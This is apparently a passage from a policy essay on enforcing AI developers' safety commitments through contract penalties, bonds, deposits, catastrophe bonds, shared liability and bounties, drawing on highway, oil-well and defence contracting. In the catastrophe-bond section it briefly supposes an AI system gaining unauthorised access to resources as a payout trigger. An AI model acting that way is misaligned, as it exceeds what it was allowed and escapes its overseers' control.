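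OpenAI's plan also requires a government evaluation before release, but the agency could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. This puts the time pressure on the agency, which might cut back its tests to finish in time if it were understaffed. A developer that was slow to provide access could also use up some of the time. Khan also points out that the plan never defines "severe risk", although several of its obligations depend on the term. Without a definition, a court could not easily decide whether a company had broken those obligations.

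### Why a contract can't impose any sum

A government that can't pass a law might try to write a large penalty into a contract, for example when it buys AI services. But courts generally enforce a sum the parties agreed on in advance only if it is meant to compensate for a breach, not to punish.

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a sum agreed in advance for a breach must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. In California, where several leading developers are based, a business challenging such a clause normally has to show that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

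Suppose a state agency buys an AI service and expects a late safety report to cost it about $40,000 a day, because its staff would have to keep using an older system. A court would probably enforce a charge of $50,000 a day, but probably not one of $5 million a day, even if the developer had agreed to it and could easily afford it.

This test fits AI safety badly because most of the harm from poor testing would fall on people outside the contract. An agency that uses a model to summarise documents loses very little if the developer is late with its tests for biological weapons risks. The parties have some latitude when a loss is hard to prove, but they still need a believable estimate of it. A watchdog group that signed a contract to receive $10 million for each missed deadline would have an even weaker case, because it would lose almost nothing when the developer was late.

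English courts take a broader view. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis* together, asking whether the sum was out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the other side perform. Barry Beavis had overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park by 56 minutes and faced a charge of £85. The company running the car park lost no money from the overstay, but the court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other drivers.

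By that reasoning, a British ministry could argue that it has a legitimate interest in public safety as well as in its own costs. It might then defend a charge well above its direct loss, though it would still have to show that the charge was not out of all proportion to that interest.

These rules apply to sums owed for breaking a contract, so a buyer can partly avoid them by offering a bonus. Instead of paying $10 million and charging $2 million for lateness, it can agree to pay $8 million plus $2 million if the report arrives on time. The developer has the same $2 million at stake either way, so if it is short of time, it has the same reason to test less thoroughly. An American court may still treat the bonus as a penalty if it is really one in disguise.

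## Performance bonds, deposits and catastrophe bonds

A fine or a late charge achieves little if the developer can't pay it. Bonds and deposits secure the money in advance, which makes the penalty more certain. Whether they also improve the safety work depends on which failure they cover.

### How a construction bond works

California, for example, requires every bid for a state contract to come with security worth at least 10% of the price, either in cash or as a surety's bond (Public Contract Code section 10167). If the winning firm then fails to sign the contract, the state keeps the money (section 10181). A firm that bids $20 million therefore has at least $2 million at stake, but only until it signs. The security doesn't cover lateness or bad work.

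A performance bond does, usually up to the full contract price. A trade body's guide, the Surety & Fidelity Association of America's *The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction* (2019), and a textbook chapter, *Surety Bonds*, describe roughly the same steps:

1. The surety examines the contractor's finances, experience, equipment and reputation, and refuses to issue a bond if it doubts that the contractor can do the job.
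2. The contractor pays a premium, which can range from 0.5% to 3% of the contract price, and agrees to repay the surety for any loss. The surety may demand the same promise from the contractor's owners or parent company.
3. If the contractor fails, the buyer formally declares it in default and the surety investigates.
4. If the surety agrees that there is a default, it helps the contractor finish, brings in another firm, or pays the buyer's extra costs.
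5. The surety recovers what it spent from the contractor, if the contractor still has the money.

In the textbook's example, a contractor defaults on a $5 million contract after receiving $1.5 million. The buyer has $3.5 million left to spend but needs $4.75 million to finish the job, and the contract also entitles the buyer to $300,000 in liquidated damages for lateness. The surety owes the buyer $1.55 million.

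A performance bond can cover late charges, but normally only as part of a larger failure. *Bruner & O'Connor on Construction Law* cites a 1994 appeals court ruling that not every breach of a construction contract is a default serious enough to involve the surety.

Buyers often expect too much of a bond. According to *Surety Bonds*, the surety may side with the contractor in a dispute, because it may be unable to get its money back if it pays a claim the contractor could have defeated. Much of the pressure on the contractor comes from its need for future bonds. A contractor whose surety takes a loss will find it hard to get another bond, so it has good reason to deal with complaints early.

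There is some evidence that bonds help. In *Supplier selection and contract enforcement*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) studied US government contracts from 2005 to 2015, using variation in the contract value at which bonds become compulsory for construction. They found that bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%, and they suggest that this was because sureties screened contractors and monitored the work. These results cover only delays and costs, so they don't rule out a decline in construction quality.

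A surety would find AI safety commitments harder to guarantee than construction work. It can judge a road builder by dozens of finished roads, but few developers have a long record of safety promises that anyone has checked. It also couldn't easily hire another firm to finish a developer's tests, because that firm would need access to the model and the developer's confidential records. The surety would probably pay money instead, which wouldn't reveal whether the model is dangerous.

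### Putting down cash

With a cash deposit, the developer's own money is at risk from the start. The holder doesn't have to persuade a surety to pay, and a developer that disagrees with the holder's decision has to challenge it to get the money back.

A cash deposit costs more to provide than a surety bond. If a developer could earn 8% a year by investing $100 million elsewhere, locking it up costs $8 million a year, less any interest the holder pays. A surety bond for the same amount would cost $2 million a year if the surety charged 2%. A solvent developer that breaks its promise loses the $100 million either way, because the surety will demand repayment of what it paid out.

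Performance bonds and deposits differ more when the developer is short of money. A surety stands to lose whatever it can't recover from the developer, so it has a reason to examine the developer's work before guaranteeing it and while it is under way. Whoever holds a deposit already has the money and may not look at the tests.

### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. The firm can lose no more than everything it has, so it has too little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Weil makes this point about AI developers in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, illustrates how large the damage from a disaster can be. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16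 trillion by one estimate.

Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and spending $1 billion on better safeguards would halve that chance. The safeguards would prevent an expected $5 billion in damage, so they are well worth the money to society. But they would save the developer only $500 million in expected payments, so a developer that cared only about its own finances wouldn't buy them.

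A smaller developer could have the same problem with an ordinary fine. In the earlier example, a late fee of $0.3 million a day made honest work cost about $2.9 million, while a thin report carried a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, or $5 million on average. If the developer can pay only $20 million, the expected fine drops to $2 million and the thin report becomes cheaper.

A surety's guarantee wouldn't change that calculation directly, since the surety could still recover only $20 million from the developer. But the surety would stand to lose the other $30 million, which would give it a reason to inspect the tests, charge a higher premium or refuse the bond. A guarantee that covered only the late fee would make matters worse if it gave the surety a reason to push the developer to finish on time but no reason to ask about the tests.

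### Texas oil wells

Oil and gas companies must seal a well with cement when they finish with it, because an unsealed well may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. A small company can avoid the expense by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well for the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to have a bond. From March 2002, the law applied to each firm when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned.

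Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that many small firms then left the industry, while the largest hardly reacted. The table, from the paper's *Online Appendix*, covers firms already producing before 1997, and its years run from March to February.

| Size of firm | Share that left in 2001 | Share that left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
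| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Cleanup improved sharply. Before the bonds, departing firms left about 0.08 orphan wells for each lease they had operated, and afterwards about 0.025. Giving more weight to firms with more leases, Boomhower estimates that orphan wells per lease fell by 65% and violations of water protection rules by 25%.

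Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces that estimate to 51%, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 97%. The blowout records cover the whole state, so they don't show which firms improved.

Part of the improvement came from safer firms replacing careless ones. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record, and that many of the drillers with the worst records left. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, and the small firms that stayed cut their output.

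This is better evidence for bonds than anything from the highway studies, but the Texas bonds secured cleanup rather than a completion date, so an operator gained nothing by sealing a well badly to finish a week sooner. Recorded violations might also have fallen because firms that wanted to keep their premiums low became better at hiding them. Concealment is a less likely explanation for the drop in orphan wells, since the state can eventually find an unsealed well.

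Four-fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $1 million, in 2010 dollars, and most of the firms that responded were in this group. Frontier developers are thousands of times larger and could easily pay for an ordinary failure, much as the biggest oil companies could pay to seal their wells. Only a catastrophe could leave them, like the small drillers, unable to pay.

### Cheap bonds and wells that change hands

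A bond gives a firm little reason to clean up if the cleanup costs far more than the bond. The advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites a finding by GAO, the congressional auditor, that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2019. The estimated cleanup cost was $71,000 per well. An operator that walked away from a typical well and lost only its bond would save nearly $69,000.

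The government later raised the minimum bonds, some of which dated from 1951. But a rule proposed in 2026 would return the minimum for a single lease to its 1960 level of $10,000. State bonds are often too small as well. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that they fell short of the average cost of sealing an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. In Texas, bonds covered a sixth of cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021).

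If the Texas bonds were similarly small in 2002, much of their effect probably came from insurers examining the firms, since the money alone wouldn't have paid for the wells.

Operators can also sell a well shortly before they would have to pay to clean it up. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. According to NBER's summary of their paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than idle wells that had stayed with the same firm. Wells sold to small firms did especially badly.

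Some of those sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs may be able to keep a weak well producing. But others let a rich company pass its liability to one that can't pay. An AI developer could try something similar by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with very little money. Construction sureties guard against this by making the parent company promise repayment before they issue the bond.

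### What would make the AI schemes pay

Three schemes for AI would pay out for quite different reasons.

| Scheme | What makes it pay | Who loses money first |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bond | A disaster that meets a definition set in advance | Investors |
| Shared residual liability | Damages too large for the responsible developer to pay | The responsible developer, then its rivals |
| Fine-insured bounty | Proof that a developer broke a rule | The developer's insurer |

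The first two pay only after serious harm, so a developer could miss every one of its own safety deadlines and owe nothing. A bounty could apply to a missed commitment, but only if a law or contract already set a fine for missing it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI disasters. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover to be licensed.

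Unlike with a performance bond, the developer forfeits nothing on a catastrophe bond when the disaster happens, and the payout may cover damages it would otherwise owe. On its own, that would weaken the developer's reason to be careful. The proposal therefore adds a surcharge to the coupon, based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices.

The article expects investors to lose an average of 2% of their money a year but to demand a coupon of 10–14% because the risk is not well understood. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could total $350 million to $500 million at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. The initial maximum of $500 million is only 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

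The incentive for safety could also be small. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for a bond of about $71 million, a rate of 14%. If a better safety score cut the rate to 10%, the developer would save about $2.9 million a year. That might pay for some extra testing, but a day's delay in releasing a valuable new model could cost more.

A developer could earn a better score by doing the safety work or, more cheaply, by concentrating on whatever the index measured. The article proposes requiring public risk data and outside audits so that investors can judge the risk themselves. Investors have good reason to look for inadequate tests because their money is at risk. But they would still depend largely on the kind of evaluations that a hurried developer can weaken, and a developer that admitted to a near miss might have to pay a higher coupon.

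The reason to hide an actual disaster is weaker, because the developer benefits from the payout. The investors are the ones who would argue that the event didn't count. How easily they could do so depends on the trigger:

- A court award is fairly accurate but slow, so victims might wait years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, allows a quick payout. But it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
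- A threshold for AI losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it also gives each company less reason to prevent its own failures.

The article suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would then confirm who was liable. If developers wrote their own triggers instead, they could choose events that were very unlikely or hard to prove. Investors would accept a low return on such a bond because they would seldom lose their money, so a low coupon would not always mean that the developer was safe.

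### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. American states already require something similar of insurance companies when one of them fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

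If a disaster caused $300 billion in damage and the responsible developer could pay $100 billion, its rivals would owe the other $200 billion. A rival with a quarter of the remaining risk would pay $50 billion, which gives it a strong reason to care about other companies' testing. Friedman hopes developers would share safety tools, agree on common practices and require audits of one another. He would add an antitrust exemption if necessary.

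Competitors run the same kinds of tests, so they could be very good at spotting superficial ones. But they would need access to information that developers normally keep from each other. The suggested formula also doesn't measure the quality of a company's tests, so a developer that tested more thoroughly wouldn't reduce its own share and would benefit only from a lower chance of disaster.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay part of the damages it owed. Friedman's main answer to this objection is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He acknowledges that bankrupting a company could backfire if it was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful company bought what was left. He argues that rivals could start paying earlier if their payments were loans that the developer had to repay.

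Friedman also accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held developers liable. That could be a serious weakness, because every developer would gain from disputing that a model had caused the damage, including rivals who might normally be glad to help prove it.

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals a much larger risk, a court would add punitive damages for the disaster that could have occurred. For this to work, near misses have to be much more common than catastrophes. If the most a developer can pay is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, these damages could account for a harm of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

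Charging so much for a near miss would give a developer a strong reason to conceal it. Concealment is harder in Weil's cases because they involve people who are harmed and can sue. A dangerous result that never left the developer's testing environment would have no such victim.

### Paying people to expose violations

A fine-insured bounty is meant to make violations harder to hide. Anyone who proves that a company broke a rule receives a reward from the fine, and the company must carry insurance to guarantee the fine is paid. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for enforcing the law more generally this way. Much like a surety, the insurer could inspect the company, set conditions and raise the premium.

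An AI developer's own staff would probably be the most useful informants. An engineer who knew that the team had barely tried to draw out a dangerous ability could earn a large sum by proving it. In the earlier example, such rewards might raise the chance of catching a thin report from 10% to 30%, enough to make honest work cheaper even with a late fee of $1 million a day.

If the reward is smaller than the fine, a developer could save money by paying an informant to keep quiet. With a $50 million fine and a $10 million reward, the developer could pay the informant $15 million and still save $35 million. If the informant received the whole fine, buying silence would save the developer nothing. But with a large reward, an employee who noticed a weak test early might wait until the company had published the report and broken the rule, because warning a manager beforehand would earn nothing.

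Bounty hunters would also look for violations that are easy to prove, and lateness is much easier to prove than thin testing. If both carried the same bounty, a developer would almost certainly lose money for being late but might go unpunished for thin testing, which would encourage it to cut corners. Offering a bounty only for poor or misdescribed tests would avoid this, but the rule would have to define such tests clearly enough for an outsider to prove a violation.

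### A deposit against a safety promise

The simplest financial penalty for a missed commitment would be a forfeitable deposit. Suppose a developer deposits $50 million and gets it back only if it publishes its safety report by day 60. As before, full testing takes 70 days, and the developer can save all ten days by spending $20 million. A thin report has a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case the holder keeps the deposit.

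Honest work costs the developer $20 million and a thin report costs $5 million on average, so the deposit encourages corner cutting, whereas the late fee of $0.3 million a day didn't. The F-35 delivery fee shrank with each day of delay, but the developer loses the whole deposit on the first late day. It therefore loses as much by being slightly late as by being caught with a worthless report.

If an examiner could catch a thin report half the time, the report's expected cost would rise to $25 million, and the developer would do better to pay for faster tests. But if money could not speed up the tests, an honest developer would be late and lose the full $50 million, so it would still do better to submit the thin report. If the holder kept the deposit only for thin or misdescribed tests, a developer that needed 70 days for testing could take that long and get its money back.

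## Contract terms that protect quality when money depends on a date

On the Kentucky road projects that Rister and Wang examined, the largest time bonus was $5,317,000, about 56 times the largest bonus for good materials ($95,000). Contractors therefore had good reason to put speed first.

One correction is to shrink the time bonus. Rister and Wang recommend capping it at 5% of construction costs, which is also the largest such bonus the federal government will help a state pay. On a $40 million project, the cap would be $2 million, still 21 times the largest materials bonus.

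The state could also pay more for quality. Rister and Wang wanted to base the amount on what a shorter-lived road costs, but Kentucky's pavements of this type were too new for anyone to know. Lee and Nabizadeh (2022), in *Impact of Incentive/Disincentive Specifications on Long-Term Asphalt Pavement Performance*, describe a formula that New Jersey has used for this:

Pay adjustment = C × (Rᴰ − Rᴱ) / (1 − Rⱽ)

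C is the cost of resurfacing the road, D is the road's design life, E is the life engineers expect given the quality of the work, and V is how long each later resurfacing lasts. R is (1 + inflation) / (1 + interest rate). Suppose resurfacing costs $10 million and lasts ten years, inflation is 3% and interest is 5%. If poor work cuts the road's life from 15 years to 12, the formula gives a deduction of about $2.5 million, which is large enough to weigh against a time bonus.

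A third option is to make the time bonus depend on quality. If a contractor's asphalt earned 94% of full pay, the state could also pay only 94% of the time bonus. A 6% cut to Kentucky's largest time bonus would be about $319,000, more than three times what any contractor earned for good materials.

### Paying for sampled quality

All of this depends on measuring quality fairly. Florida divides ordinary asphalt into lots of 4,000 tons, usually splits each lot into four parts, and tests every part at random. For density, engineers take five cores from each part. From the average and the spread of the results, the state estimates how much of the material meets the specification, and sets the pay for each property:

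Pay (%) = 55 + 0.5 × share within the limits (%)

A contractor gets full pay for a property if 90% of the material is within the limits, and a 5% bonus if all of it is. The state then averages the pay percentages for all the properties, with density counting for 40%. If only 60% of the material meets the density limits, the pay for density is 85%. If every other property earns full pay, the contractor receives 94% of the price and loses $24,000 on a $400,000 lot. If the average falls below 75%, the contractor has to remove the asphalt and lay it again.

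Florida pays contractors based on their own test results, after checking them. A regulator that couldn't run every AI safety test itself could likewise rely on developers' results after checking them.

*Quality-Related Pay Adjustment Factors for Pavements* (Hanna, 2013) summarises a survey of 37 state highway agencies, in which the most common maximum bonus for quality was 5%. Hanna prefers a smooth pay formula like Florida's to a schedule with steps. South Carolina uses steps for the mix of stone sizes in one kind of asphalt, where one bad result cuts that part of the pay to 90% and two cut it to 75%. A contractor close to a step has a lot to gain from disputing a single result. Hanna also suggests a retest before the state orders a contractor to tear up a road.

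There is little evidence that these payments lead to better roads. Lee and Nabizadeh looked at Florida roads 12 to 14 years after construction and found almost no correlation between pay scores and cracking. When they sorted the roads into categories by damage, higher scores were associated with a lower chance of cracking and of ravelling, where the surface loses its stones. Over half of the sampled stretches had no cracks, so there was little damage to explain. Every road had pay adjustments, so the study can't show whether the money changed how anyone worked.

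Averaging lets good results hide a bad one. Under Florida's formula, a lot with no material inside the density limits would still average 82% pay if every other property earned full pay. An AI developer shouldn't be able to offset a poor result on a biological weapons test with an excellent one on a hacking test. Georgia has a better rule for one type of asphalt, which bases pay on the lowest score if two or more properties fall short.

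An examiner can also rerun a random sample of the tests. Suppose a safety report rests on 40 tests, eight of them cursory, and the examiner reruns five at random. If a rerun always exposes a cursory test, the examiner has a 69% chance of catching at least one. If only one of the 40 is cursory, the chance falls to 12.5%. Random checks work well for finding general sloppiness but can easily miss a single neglected test, so the examiner should always rerun the tests for the worst dangers.

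### Warranties

A warranty makes the contractor repair defects that appear within a set period after the work is finished. Some states add one to an A+B road contract and call the result A+B+C. The state can still choose the winner on price (A) and time (B) alone and require every bidder to accept the warranty (C). If each day counts as $10,000, a bid of $10.3 million and 60 days scores $10.9 million and beats a bid of $10 million and 100 days, which scores $11 million.

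A warranty ought to discourage rushing, since the contractor pays for its own bad work, but the results are mixed. Goldbaum (2012), in *Cost-Benefit Evaluation of Short-Term Warranties for Hot Mix Asphalt Pavements*, matched ten Colorado projects with three- or five-year warranties to ten without. Building and monitoring the warranted roads cost $12,635 more per lane-mile. The warranted roads were cheaper to maintain, but after about ten years they were slightly rougher and had deeper ruts (0.22 inches against 0.17). The contractors said afterwards that they would do very little differently, which suggests that the warranty hardly affected their work.

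*Statistical Assessment of the Cost Effectiveness of Highway Pavement Warranty Contracts* (2016) is more favourable to warranties. Pavements under warranty lasted 10% longer, and routine maintenance after the warranty period cost up to 194% more on roads without a warranty. Standard contracts were still 6–15% more cost-effective, probably because warranties raise the price.

Somebody also has to enforce a warranty. Michigan has used warranties more widely than any other state, according to its transportation director. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reported in about 2003 that the state's oversight costs fell after it adopted them. But a state audit later found that Michigan's transportation department (MDOT) had not made sure contractors did the repairs, according to *Audit Slams MDOT Over Road Warranties* (Pluta, 2015). Slightly more than half of the expired warranty contracts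 needed corrective work, according to Equipment World's *Michigan DOT doesn’t hold contractors to project warranties, audit finds* (2015). MDOT (2023) later declined to evaluate whether its warranties were worth the money, citing inconclusive earlier reviews, limited resources and the legislature's insistence on keeping them.

Weapons warranties look worse. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) found that the Pentagon received about $1 in direct benefit for every $19 it spent on them. That ratio is a slightly unfair measure, because a warranty that prevented defects would produce few claims. But programme officials also told GAO that warranties did not motivate contractors to improve quality.

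For AI, a warranty could require a developer to redo its tests at its own expense if somebody later found an ability that the tests had missed. But testing methods improve quickly, so a careful test from March may look weak by December. The standard should therefore be whether the developer used the best methods available at the time. A warranty also offers little protection against a rare catastrophe.

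### Holding money back until someone accepts the work

A buyer can also keep part of each payment until the work passes inspection. If it retains 5% of a $20 million road contract, it holds $1 million at the end, and might release half when the road opens and the rest a year later. None of the highway studies isolates the effect of retention on defects. Retention can also be too small, as in the F-35 programme, where the Pentagon withheld only about 6% of each jet's value. A developer that makes a promise to the public receives no payments for it that anyone could retain, so it would have to put down a deposit instead.

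The person who releases the money should not work for the contractor. Typically, the contractor says it has finished, and an independent engineer inspects the work and either accepts it or lists what is wrong. Acceptance stops the late charge and starts the warranty.

The contract should also specify whether the late charge accrues during the inspection. Suppose a developer submits a safety report on the due date and the examiner takes 15 days to read it. If the report is adequate, the developer should owe nothing for those days. If the examiner finds it too thin, the charge should run from the due date until the developer submits one that passes, so that the developer gains no time by submitting a thin report that the examiner catches.

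Some contracts let a firm pay for a defect instead of fixing it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes such a term in the NEC4 Alliance Contract, a British standard form, under which a defect that causes work to miss an agreed target leads to a charge instead of a repair. That may be sensible when a building is slightly too noisy, but a developer should always have to redo a defective safety test.

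### More time when the cause is genuine

A contractor that hits rock nobody knew about can often get more time if it reports the rock promptly and shows how long it will delay the job. An AI developer that finds an unexpected danger is in a similar position, except that it can more easily pretend it found nothing.

The buyer should also avoid charging for the same delay twice. If a state's liquidated damages already include the cost of delay to the public, FHWA advises leaving that cost out of any separate time charge. A developer could similarly be charged twice for one late report if it owed that report to both a regulator and a government customer.

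More detailed contract terms can lead to more disputes. Pinsent Masons cites 1986 research by the Construction Industry Institute, which found that charges on their own had no effect on contractors' performance or made it worse. Bonuses could improve some aspects of performance, but they required more detailed contracts, which led to more disputes. The research is old, and the disputes may have arisen because the terms were unfamiliar, but it is still a reason to keep the clauses short.

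### Three illustrative clauses

The draft contract terms below are illustrations with invented sums. They assume that a law authorises the payments, because an American court might refuse to enforce such large amounts under a contract alone.

| Term | Safety report due 1 March | Security upgrade due 1 July | Test required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No adequate report by the date | One employee acting alone can still copy the model weights | Release before the examiner accepts the test |
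| Who decides | An examiner the regulator appoints and pays | Break-in testers the regulator appoints and pays | An examiner the regulator appoints and pays |
| Payment | $100,000 a day after five days' grace, up to $3 million | $100,000 a day from a $5 million deposit | 200 days of the model's revenue |
| Extension | For a new danger, reported within three days with evidence | For a new gap, reported within three days, if temporary protection is in place | Unnecessary, because waiting carries no charge |
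| If a later audit finds thin work | $50 million, and the developer redoes the tests | The developer forfeits a separate $15 million deposit and fixes the gap | The same 200 days of revenue, and limits on the model until it passes |

In each case, the developer would owe a penalty for superficial work only after a second team had repeated the check. A developer that reported its own mistake before an auditor found it would have to correct it, but would owe at most the late fee for the extra days. It would therefore gain nothing by submitting a superficial report on time and admitting the problem later.

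On 20 February, testers discover that the model can help with a kind of attack that none of their planned tests covered. Investigating it will cost $1 million and delay the report until 26 March. If the developer tells the examiner and gets an extension, it pays only the $1 million for testing. If the examiner wrongly refuses the extension, the developer also owes 20 days of late fees, for a total of $3 million. If the developer leaves the discovery out of the report and has a 10% chance of being caught, its average cost is $5 million. Disclosure costs less even if the examiner wrongly refuses, because the cap keeps the late fee low.

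The pressure stops once the developer reaches the cap, a drawback the F-35 delivery fee shares. If a report is still missing after 90 days and the developer has no extension, the regulator could treat it as deliberately withheld and charge the full $50 million.

**The security upgrade.** On 21 June, engineers find unprotected copies of the weights on a backup system. Securing them will take until 31 July. An honest developer reports the gap confidentially and cuts off access to the backups. It loses nothing if the examiner grants an extension, but loses $3 million for 30 days of delay if the examiner refuses.

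A dishonest developer could announce on 1 July that it had finished, then quietly complete the repair by the end of the month. The break-in testers would have only 30 days to find the gap. If they had a 5% chance of finding it, hiding it would cost the developer $750,000 on average, far less than the $3 million. The examiner should therefore grant the extension whenever the gap is real, even if the developer was careless to miss it earlier. The public would learn the length of the extension but not the location of the gap, because revealing the location would help thieves.

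A developer plans to release a model on 1 June and expects it to bring in an extra $2 million a day. On 25 May it finds a new danger that requires 20 more days of testing, which would delay the release and cost $40 million in sales. If it hides the danger and releases on time, it risks a $400 million payment. On average, hiding costs the same as waiting if the chance of detection is 10%, and $120 million if the chance is 30%.

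Because the payment depends on revenue, the break-even chance of detection is still 10% if the model would earn $20 million a day. A longer delay would require a higher chance of detection, such as 30% for 60 days of extra testing. The examiner could reduce the cost of waiting by allowing a limited release, for example with the dangerous function blocked.

Reporting the problem can also be expensive under the first clause if the model is already on sale. Even if the late fee is zero, the developer might have to restrict a product that earns millions of dollars a day. An extension can't remove that cost, so the penalty for concealment would have to reflect the model's revenue in this case too.

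### Would easy extensions make the promise empty?

A developer could claim to have found a new danger whenever it was running late, much as Maryland's contractors pointed to changes in the plans. If extensions are almost automatic, the 1 March deadline may no longer affect when the developer finishes.

Asking for evidence is a better way to discourage false claims than charging for each extension, which would also punish developers that tell the truth. A developer that has found a danger can easily hand over the test records within three days, and the examiner can try to reproduce the result. Inventing a danger convincingly is much harder, and few companies would want to tell a regulator that their model is more dangerous than it is.

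On the original date, the developer should also publish everything it has finished. If the new danger affects two of 40 tests, the other 38 are still due on 1 March, and the extension lasts only as long as the two affected tests require. The regulator can publish the number and length of each company's extensions, which would draw attention to a developer that finds a new danger before every deadline.

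Some developers would still get extensions they didn't deserve, for example by holding back a real but minor finding until the week before the deadline. If the commitment is to publish a report, the public might then get it a few weeks late. Refusing a genuine request could do more harm, because the report might arrive on time but leave out the danger. Extensions are riskier for security commitments because the weights may be easier to steal during the extra month, so the developer has to put temporary protection in place before it gets one.
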